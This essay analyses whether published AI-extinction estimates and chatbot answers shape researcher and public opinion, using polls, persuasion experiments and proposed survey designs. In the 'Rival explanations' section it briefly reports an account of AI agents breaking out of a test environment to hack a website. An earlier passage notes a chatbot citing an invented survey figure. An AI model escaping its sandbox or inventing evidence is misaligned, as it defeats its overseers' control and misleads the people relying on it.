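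More expensive models gave higher estimates, which simple repetition doesn't easily explain. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (pieces of words) to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they may retain more of what people have written, including the high estimates, or handle the arguments differently.

Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but widened their ranges, mostly upwards. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some knowledge of what they can do, but says the results don't establish this.

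Kauk proposes testing whether models' estimates stay the same when developers leave published figures out of the training text. A much weaker test is to tell models to ignore those figures. In Opper's *Consider the catastrophic risk probability from advanced artificial intelligence*, a user asked models to calculate the risk from first principles without using anyone else's estimate. The median of 49 answers was 21%, and the answers ranged from about 1% to 64%.

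We would expect a range this wide if published figures normally keep the answers close together. But the question also covered catastrophes short of extinction, and multiplying several invented probabilities gives widely varying results anyway. Some answers didn't match their own calculations. Grok 4's factors multiplied to 7.8%, but it reported 12% after adding a vaguely described extra term. A model also can't remove the influence of its training text just because a user tells it to.

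### Do models share errors, and do people absorb them?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses "epistemic monoculture" to mean a loss of variety in people's judgements when they rely on AI systems that make the same mistakes. This does harm only if the models are biased, they share the same biases, and people absorb them. Spiro tested all three conditions on Metaculus questions with known outcomes.

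The first condition held for the models in the study, though newer models have since replaced them. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively.

For the second condition, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two models, and concluded that the models behave almost like a single forecaster. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from a 2014 study that used different questions.

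The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so any two forecasters' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people enter random, unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is

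0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

although the two have nothing in common.

All three models erred in the same direction, which is better evidence of shared bias. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found that eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people when judging whether an argument would change their view. Kauk's results show that models also agree closely about AI risk, but nobody can check whether an estimate of 10% is wrong.

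Spiro tested the third condition on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Community predictions shifted towards the forecasts that models later gave, but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, the community prediction had moved only about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 7%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

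The timing also limits this result. Spiro used the first community prediction after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only about two months. The models that supplied the forecasts came later and were much less accurate than the Metaculus community. Newer models forecast far better, so forecasters have more reason to follow them now.

Spiro also compared human and model biases across five topics, such as technology and health. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text, which fits Kauk's explanation for the 10%. But the comparison covers only five topics, and people and models were again judged against the same outcomes. If most of the technologies on the list failed to arrive, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology, whether or not one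 had learned from the other.

### How much can a conversation change someone's opinion?

The closest example on AI risk is a chatbot designed to convince people that AI is likely to kill everyone. In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, the post announcing it, a user reported that the chatbot had cited a survey figure that didn't exist. The post's author accepted that the figure was invented but said it was close to real ones. Chatbots can therefore spread invented estimates as well as published ones.

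The makers measured the chatbot's effect by asking users how much it had changed their minds, and only some users answered. A commenter on another copy of the post suggested surveying people before and after they used the chatbot, and the author promised to look into this.

Controlled experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions considerably when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which the most advanced models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an American experiment on immigration in which 57% of the effect remained after five weeks and chatbots were no more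 persuasive than people.

A conversation could therefore still affect a poll answer some weeks later. But these conversations presented arguments for one side over several minutes, so their effects are probably a rough upper limit on the effect on a user who asks one question and reads "about 10%". Hackenburg and colleagues found that even a 200-word persuasive message was much less effective than a conversation.

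In Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues' *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), some participants discussed feminism aloud with GPT-4o, which had no instruction to take a side. Their opinions moved about 0.37 points in a pro-feminist direction on an 11-point scale. A model that consistently gives 10% as its estimate of AI risk could likewise influence its users without anyone intending it to.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closer to the subject of AI. In the study, 4,088 Americans each discussed a proposal with one of six models, which were not told to persuade anyone. About half of the 65 proposals concerned how AI chatbots should behave. Of the people who discussed those, 43.8% said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but this is the average size of moves in either direction, and it includes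 the random changes that occur whenever people answer a question twice.

People's answers became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in a control group that chatted about travel. They should have become more alike if the models had drawn everyone towards the same position. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found that talking to a chatbot made people's choices in 30 tasks more alike. The effect may depend on whether a chatbot gives everyone the same answer or adapts to what each person already thinks. Kauk's results suggest that users who simply ask for an estimate of extinction risk will get similar answers.

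Some experiments found little or no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but neither changed how much people donated. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues report in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* that a short chat in April 2023 did not change people's feelings about AI in general. Distrust can also weaken a chatbot's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Users who suspect an AI company's chatbot of downplaying AI's dangers might discount its answer too.

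Numerical forecasts resemble p(doom) more than political opinions do. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea. Some had a chatbot that gave careful forecasting advice, some had one instructed to be overconfident, and the rest had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both forecasting chatbots reduced individuals' errors by 24% to 28%.

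The effect on each group's median was unclear. Over all six questions, the group with the overconfident chatbot had the most accurate medians. Without one unusual question about Bitcoin, its medians were the least accurate, with almost twice the error of the group that received no forecasts, although its members were still individually more accurate. Users of the earnings site Estimize also made better individual forecasts but had a worse average. In the chatbot experiment, however, this pattern appears only when the Bitcoin question is left out, a choice made after seeing the results.

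The formula for feedback gives a rough estimate of how much chatbots might shift the results of a poll on extinction. Suppose a fifth of respondents asked a chatbot about the risk, were told 10%, and gave that figure a weight of 0.25. If their estimates would otherwise have averaged 24%, as in AI Impacts' poll of Americans, the poll's mean would fall by 0.7 percentage points. The ESPAI researchers' mean would fall by 0.3 points, but their median could rise, because 10% is below their mean and above their median.

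## How much of the change in AI risk opinion could published figures explain?

Published figures probably explain only a small part of the change in opinion about AI risk. If a group copies its own last survey result, this delays changes in its answers but can't start a trend. A figure from outside the group can start one, but most figures in circulation would shift the public's average by only a point or two if people gave them a plausible amount of weight.

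Opinion has also changed less than many headlines suggest. AI researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, and Americans were no more worried about extinction in April 2026 than in April 2023. The largest change is among American liberals. Published figures don't easily explain it, because conservatives could read the same figures and their opinions didn't change.

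### Researchers' risk estimates and timelines

ESPAI's question about long-run impact has kept the same form since 2016, so its rounds can be compared.

| Round | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Year with a 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |

The general extinction question also had a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Timelines changed much more. The date in the last column moved one year earlier between the first and second rounds, and 13 years earlier between the second and third, which were only a year apart. The date for machines taking over all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

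Researchers could look up earlier results on timelines as easily as those on extinction. If they had mostly copied published figures, their timeline answers in 2023 would have stayed close to the earlier date of 2060. They did not, so something else, very probably the release of ChatGPT and its successors between the two rounds, influenced their answers more than the published date.

A stable median can hide a lot of movement. Suppose a fifth of respondents answer exactly 5%, two fifths answer less and two fifths answer more. Almost a tenth of the whole sample could then switch from below 5% to above it without changing the median. In the actual surveys, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a year of prominent warnings about extinction. The well-known 5% figure may have pulled some high answers down. But AI Impacts had also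 widened its sample from two conferences to six venues, so the new respondents may have been less worried to begin with.

These surveys all predate the events of 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to those events. In November, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of the race between AI developers, still gave 5% to 10% as the range of medians from researcher surveys. Its main results use another published figure, the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the estimated benefit of coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21. New numbers about AI risk can therefore depend heavily on old ones even when they don't come from a survey.

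*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Because this is a news report, anyone comparing the result with ESPAI would need the original survey's wording, sample and response rate. Even then, the result measures a policy preference, which can change while a researcher's probability estimate stays the same. For example, a researcher who still puts the risk at 5% could start to favour a slowdown because governments now seem willing to enforce one.

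### What the American public has said since 2023

The best evidence on public opinion comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked people since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and another 1,989 that November. It has also published results for March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure for the same outcome from late 2024.

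| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for a difference between two of them is about 5.5 points. The rise from 36% in late 2024 to 45%, an increase of a quarter, is therefore probably real, but the difference between 45% and the 46% recorded in April 2023 is too small to indicate a change. Whether concern appears to have grown thus depends on which poll is used as the starting point. The April 2023 figure may have been unusually high, because that poll came less than two weeks after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

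Concern about extinction rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, but this doesn't look like the effect of an extinction estimate, because the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, and the loss of human creativity each rose by 5 points over the same months. An extinction estimate should have affected the extinction question most, while a more negative view of AI in general would affect all four.

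YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each figure came from only about 300 people and had a margin of error of 7 points.

It is less clear when the gap opened. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction. Either ideology divides people on this question more than party does, or much of the gap opened after April. Some people may also have changed what they call themselves. If worried moderates started calling themselves liberals, concern among liberals would rise without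 anyone becoming more worried.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. It also repeated older estimates from Hinton, Musk and Amodei, the highest of which was Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

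*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists later, higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Irving gave no time limit. Williams's covers three years and assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds an estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who called that chance "ridiculously high".

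All of these figures are individuals' estimates, so whatever they did to public opinion was not feedback in the strict sense.

Several polls came out within a month. The Express Tribune reported that Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on 8 October.

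Earlier polls on similar subjects are available for comparison. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July.

| After Coxon's post | Nearest earlier question |
|---|---|
| Politico: 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Argument: 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
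| Quinnipiac University Poll: 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | YouGov: 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race |
| AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 68% say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Same question in March: little changed |

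Only the last row compares identical questions, and it shows almost no change. In the other rows, differences in wording could explain most or all of the gap. For example, someone who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely can still call the risk "moderate". In October 2025, long before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, about twice The Argument's later 27%.

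The answer options matter too. In YouGov's April poll, 18% of people chose "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving those people out raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 55% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to about 74%, which narrows the gap by roughly a third. This doesn't account for the difference in wording, as "could potentially threaten" is weaker than "will cause the end".

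In another survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI. Instead, it was slightly lower than the 45% who were concerned about AI in April 2026, though a difference that small could be due to chance. ESPAI's two extinction questions showed the same pattern.

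There is some evidence that opinion did move in September. YouGov headlined its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's stable result, because people can become more worried about a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse. If the warnings had an effect, one would also expect the change to be limited to catastrophic risk. But the warnings came with much other news, and none of the polls could separate the effect of the estimates from that of everything else.

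### Can a group's own last result create a trend?

A simple model shows what copying does to a repeated survey. Suppose everyone gives the last published mean a weight *w* and their own independent impression the rest. Then

reported mean = (1 − *w*) × mean independent impression + *w* × last published mean

Let *w* be 0.3. This value is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the weight for AI risk, though it is close to the 37% in Becker and colleagues' trivia experiments. Suppose the published mean and the mean independent impression are both 5%, and then a new AI system raises the impression to 15%. The next survey will report

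0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%

and the one after that

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 12% = 14.1%

Later results approach 15% but never pass it. If impressions had stayed at 5%, every result would have too. Copying the group's last result therefore delays a trend but does not create one.

The delay can still mislead people about timing. Someone who sees 5%, 12% and 14.1% may conclude that researchers became more worried in both years, although their impressions changed only once. If impressions rise steadily, the reported mean eventually rises at the same rate but stays below them by *w*/(1 − *w*) times the change per round. With a weight of 0.3 and impressions rising by 2 points per round, the gap is about 0.9 points.

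A bad first survey could also produce the same series of results. Suppose impressions were 15% all along, but an unusual sample made the first published mean 5%. The next two results would again be 12% and 14.1%. Opinion would seem to have risen, but only because the first survey was wrong and copying carried part of its error into the results of the next several years.

If we apply the model roughly to ESPAI's timelines, researchers' independent impressions changed by more than the published dates did. With a weight of 0.3, the reported shift of 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, requires impressions to have shifted by 13/0.7, or about 19 years, from 2060 to 2041. The next survey would then report about 2043 even if nothing new had happened in AI, and readers might mistake this four-year change for a response to recent progress.

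Under the model, copying alone is also unlikely to have kept the extinction median at 5%. If typical impressions had risen to 15% before the 2023 round, respondents would have needed to give the old figure a weight above 0.9 to keep the reported median below 6%. That is far more weight than people gave others' estimates in the experiments. Most researchers' views of extinction risk probably hadn't changed much by then, although rounding to 5% may have hidden a smaller change.

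### How far could an outside figure move the public?

A figure from outside the group can start a change, because it needn't match what the group already believes. By the same formula as for feedback, its effect on the average is

share exposed × weight × (published figure − current belief)

In AI Impacts' poll of Americans, the median first estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 11%. If that is the public's typical belief, and half of people see ESPAI's 5% and give it a weight of 0.3, the public's estimate would shift by 0.5 × 0.3 × (5 − 11), or −0.9 percentage points. The exposure and weight are again illustrative, but any positive values would also give a decrease.

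The same calculation gives the following results for individuals' estimates, which don't all cover the same outcome or period.

| Published figure | Shift if half of people see it |
|---|---|
| 5% (ESPAI median) | −0.9 points |
| 10% (the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate) | −0.2 points |
| 25% (Amodei) | +2.1 points |
| 50% (Irving) | +5.9 points |
| 70% (Williams) | +8.9 points |

Only the extreme figures have a large effect, and probably fewer than half of Americans saw them. If one person in twenty saw the 70% figure, the shift would be 0.9 points. People may also give an extreme estimate less weight because they find it hard to believe. Distrust would reduce every effect. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, but 26% thought such warnings were marketing.

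A published figure can also affect people for reasons other than its size. Someone who already puts the risk at 11% learns nothing alarming from "more than 10%", but may be shocked to hear it from a person whose job is to make AI safe. Axios wrote that people outside the AI companies heard a safety alarm where researchers meant to express uncertainty. If so, Hubinger's post could have raised concern even among people who already put the risk above 10%, and the formula would not account for this.

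In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, the effect was like one person in four moving up a step on a five-point scale. For a rough estimate of the wider effect, suppose the September coverage had the same effect on concern, reached half of Americans and didn't fade. One person in eight would then have moved up a step. In YouGov's April poll, 22% of people were "not very concerned" about extinction. If one in eight of them moved up, the share who were at least somewhat concerned would rise by about 3 points, from 45% to 48%. That would be hard to detect in a poll of 1,100 people, and it is far smaller than the 19-point rise among liberals.

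### Rival explanations

Coxon's post reached people who had already heard a lot of worrying news about AI. In July, *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework that could slow development. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely shared account of how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken out of a test environment to hack the website Hugging Face. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) describes already preparing an essay on out-of-control AI when Coxon resigned, and then watching dozens of politicians call for new safety rules.

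People who grew more worried because an AI system hacked a website were responding to direct evidence about AI rather than to anyone's estimate of the risk. The estimates and the incidents also reinforced each other, since a 10% risk sounds more believable after a real hack. To separate their effects, pollsters would have to ask the same question just before 8 September and again soon after, and even then they would measure the combined effect of the post, the estimates and the politicians' response.

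Opinions also changed a lot on AI issues unrelated to extinction estimates. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. People's own experience, local disputes and ordinary news coverage can evidently move opinion by 10 points or more. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) also shows that concern was growing in June, before the September warnings.

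The Annenberg surveys are especially useful because 93% of the people in the first also answered the second. Opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points among those who answered both, so a change in who responded can't explain it. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, not a significant change. Any rise in general pessimism about AI just before September was therefore too small for a survey of this size to detect.

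Other polls mostly drew new samples each time, so changes in who answers can affect their results more. YouGov weights its results by past vote and party, among other things. That keeps the political balance steady, but it can't correct for people who skip a survey about AI because the subject bores or frightens them.

Political leaders are a more promising explanation for the gap between liberals and conservatives. President Trump dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, so these statements would tend to raise concern among liberals and hold it down among conservatives. If incidents and AI progress were raising everyone's concern, Trump's reassurance may have offset the increase among conservatives, leaving them at about 45%.

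The September polls seem to support this, but the size of the political gap depends heavily on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap was wider in YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

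Democrats and Republicans already differed on AI policy in February and March, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AP-NORC result may reflect that disagreement more than a new one about AI's dangers.

Published figures alone don't explain the split well. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned in 2023, so an estimate that both groups saw and trusted equally should have moved them by similar amounts. Instead, concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. By contrast, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, as we would expect from a shared cause. For the figures to explain the split, conservatives must have missed or ignored them. Experiments on climate change give little reason to expect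 this, since conservatives who read about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of it at least as much as liberals did. And if conservatives ignored the figures because Trump had dismissed the danger, the party cue would explain most of the split.

The researchers' stable median is also evidence against the idea that published alarm makes later respondents more alarmed. By late 2023 the 5% figure had been public for years, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement warning of extinction, yet the median did not rise and fewer respondents gave high estimates. The published figure may have drawn answers slightly towards 5%, or it may have had no effect. Timelines changed by 13 years over the same period, which suggests that AI progress is the main influence on researchers' answers, at least on questions where they can see the progress for themselves.

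## How can surveys separate learning from copying?

Randomly choosing who sees published figures is the most reliable way to find out whether those figures change people's answers. Economists have done this for years with forecasts of inflation and recession, but nobody seems to have done it with AI researchers. Random assignment can show how far a figure moves people's answers, but researchers need further measures to tell whether people learned from the figure or merely copied it.

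A trend line can't settle either question. Suppose the median estimate of extinction risk rises from 5% to 8% in a year when a company releases a much more capable AI system and a widely reported survey gives a figure of 10%. Respondents may have reacted to the new system, drifted towards the 10% without thinking about it, or decided that the people in the survey knew something they didn't. Even proof that the survey caused the rise wouldn't show that anyone had made a mistake, because it can be reasonable to defer to better-informed colleagues.

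### A test that deceives nobody

Rothschild and Malhotra had to invent their poll figures, but an experiment could use ESPAI's real results without deceiving anyone, because the median and mean of the same answers differ so much. The organisers would randomly divide researchers into three groups. They would tell one group that the median answer in 2023 was 5%, tell another that the mean was 16.2%, and tell the third nothing. Everyone would then answer the same extinction question. Afterwards, the organisers should show everyone both figures, since either one alone gives an unbalanced picture.

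Suppose people would average 16.2% again if they saw no figure, and that those who see one give it a weight of 0.3 in their answer. The group that saw the median would then average 12.8%. The group that saw the mean would still average 16.2%, but its answers would be closer together. An answer of 5% would become 8.4%, and an answer of 50% would become about 40%. The organisers should therefore compare the spread of answers as well as the averages. In this example the standard deviation falls by 30% in both groups, and a few hundred people per group should be enough to detect that.

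Reading any figure makes people think about the subject, which could change their answers by itself. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Experiments*, a review of such studies, that giving each group different information helps to control for these side effects. A group that sees nothing is still useful for measuring the effect of publishing a figure rather than none.

The closest precedent is an experiment on recession forecasts. Roth and Wohlfart (2019), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely it was that the economy would shrink in the last quarter of 2017. They then showed each person one forecaster's estimate from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, either 5% or the survey's highest, 35%. People gave the forecast they saw a weight of about a third, close to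 the 0.3 in the example.

### How many people would it take?

Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers and *d* the smallest difference between two groups' averages that the organisers want to detect. The number of people they need in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 points for the general extinction question. To detect a difference of 2 points, each group therefore needs

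2 × 7.84 × 23² / 2² ≈ 2,070 people

The two published figures are 11.2 points apart, so a 2-point difference between the groups that saw them would mean that respondents gave the figure they saw a weight of about 0.18.

| Difference to detect | Weight it implies | People per group | People per group, with a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.09 | 8,290 | 2,990 |
| 2 points | 0.18 | 2,070 | 750 |
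| 3 points | 0.27 | 920 | 330 |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 330 | 120 |

Three groups of 2,070 would require 6,210 people, more than twice the 2,778 who answered the 2023 survey. At that survey's 15% response rate, the organisers would have to write to about 41,000 researchers, but they had only 18,500 working addresses. If they instead divided the 2,778 respondents among the three groups, they could detect a difference of about 3 points.

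The last column shows how many respondents are needed if everyone answers once before seeing any figure, so that the organisers can allow for where each person started. When first and second answers have a correlation of *r*, this multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². The table assumes an illustrative correlation of 0.8, which reduces the number by nearly two thirds. People who have just given an answer may stick to it to look consistent, which would hide some of the effect. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies in which this made little difference, and organisers could check by asking a random half of respondents for a first answer.

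A wider gap between the figures would also help. Roth and Wohlfart's forecasts were 30 points apart, so a weight of a third on the forecast produced a difference of about 10 points. ESPAI's organisers could get a similar gap by using two individual respondents' answers as the figures, but that would test the influence of one anonymous person rather than a published aggregate.

### Did people learn, or only repeat the number?

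Two additions to the experiment would help separate learning from anchoring. One group could see a true but irrelevant 5%, such as a sales tax rate, before answering. If it lowered their estimates as much as the ESPAI median did, the median's effect would probably be anchoring too. The organisers could also tell some people that 5% was the median of 1,321 answers and tell others that it was one respondent's answer, which is also true. If people are learning, those told it was the median should change their estimates more.

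Surveys can also check whether related beliefs change. People who saw the pessimistic recession forecast also became more worried about losing their own jobs, and Roth and Wohlfart found that this effect came mainly from groups that past recessions had hit harder. Someone who was only repeating a number would have no reason to worry more about their own job. Among college graduates, those who were less sure of their first answers gave the forecast more weight, as a sensible learner would. People without a degree showed no such pattern, so learning may describe some respondents better than others. Organisers of an AI survey could ask about support for safety research, or ask respondents to describe the risk in words instead of percentages.

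A follow-up a few weeks later, with no figures in the questionnaire, would show whether the effect lasts. Anchoring and the wish to please the organisers should weaken with time. Roth and Wohlfart reached 65% of their respondents again after two weeks, and the weight on the forecast had fallen from 0.32 to 0.13 by then. At a weight of 0.13, the two ESPAI figures would produce a difference of only 1.5 points. Detecting it without using respondents' first answers would take about 3,900 people per group, and the organisers would have to recruit more at the start to allow for dropouts.

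But a lasting effect doesn't prove that people learned something. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) had students draw a random price, say whether they would pay it for goods such as a keyboard or a dinner, and then give the most they would pay. Students who drew higher prices were willing to pay more, and the effect was weaker but still present eight weeks later. People value a dinner according to taste, so the result may not carry over to probabilities. Even so, surveys should use a follow-up in addition to the other checks, not in place of them.

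### Cheaper measures

Organisers who can't run an experiment can at least ask respondents which figures they have seen. This would give the share of respondents who have been exposed, which every calculation about feedback has so far had to assume. The question should come after the risk question, so that it doesn't remind people of a number before they give their own. It should also ask them to recall the figure, because someone who remembers ESPAI's result as 20% has been exposed to something other than the median. Respondents may not know they have been exposed indirectly, for instance through a chatbot.

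Asking people about their past exposure to AI risk can't show how it affected their opinions. Before the Harvard talk, people's estimates had no significant correlation with how much they told Kestin and Soares they had already heard about the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by contrast, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The Harvard audience had chosen to come to a talk about extinction, so even those new to the subject were probably more worried than most people. Both surveys asked about familiarity with ideas or arguments, which is different from having seen a particular estimate.

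Asking separately for independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs gives a rough measure of deference. A researcher who answers 30% and 12% respectively, and who knows of only one published figure, 5%, has moved 18 of the 25 points towards it, a weight of 0.72. But people may not be able to tell which part of their view is their own. Asking both questions in the experiment would help. If people use the published median as evidence, it should change their all-things-considered beliefs but not their independent impressions. If both change, the number has influenced people in a way they can't report.

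Surveys can collect a first answer before showing any results, as Metaculus and Estimize do by hiding their aggregates. This provides at least one set of answers that the current figure hasn't influenced, though figures people saw earlier may still have influenced them. As with the Delphi study, measuring how much the results change people's answers also requires a comparison group that isn't shown any results.

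Re-interviewing the same people rules out a change in who responds as the cause of a shift in opinion. It also requires far fewer respondents than drawing a new sample each time. If people's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, then 415 people who answer both rounds can detect a 2-point change as reliably as two separate samples of 2,070. But a panel doesn't show why its members changed their answers, and being on one may make people read more about AI than they otherwise would.

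Comparing answers from just before and just after a release comes closer to showing whether the release changed them, provided that little else happens in those days. Organisers could improve the comparison by choosing the release date at random, so that it would coincide with other AI news only by chance. AI Impacts could run a similar test by including the link to past results in a random half of its invitations. In 2022, it varied the logos and affiliations in its invitations and saw no systematic difference in response rates.

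Both of these tests dilute the effect, because most people won't notice a release or click on a link. Suppose a tenth of respondents see the median, and seeing it lowers their average by 3.4 points. The average for everyone then falls by 0.34 points, and detecting that would take more than 70,000 people on each side of the comparison. A null result from an ordinary poll would therefore provide almost no evidence about how the figure affected the people who saw it.

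### What can people's guesses about each other reveal?

Some methods ask people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, then use those predictions to try to correct for shared information. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

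They illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people answer yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. When the researchers asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 33% correctly answered no, McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton. On average, the students had predicted that 23% would. "No" was ten points more common than predicted, so the rule selects it, even though two thirds of the students said yes.

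The rule works here because the two sides know different things. People who believe Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered. Both sides therefore predict more yes votes than there are.

Across 490 questions with known answers, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. One test, on art prices, resembles the problem with published figures. Everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes to select a high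 price.

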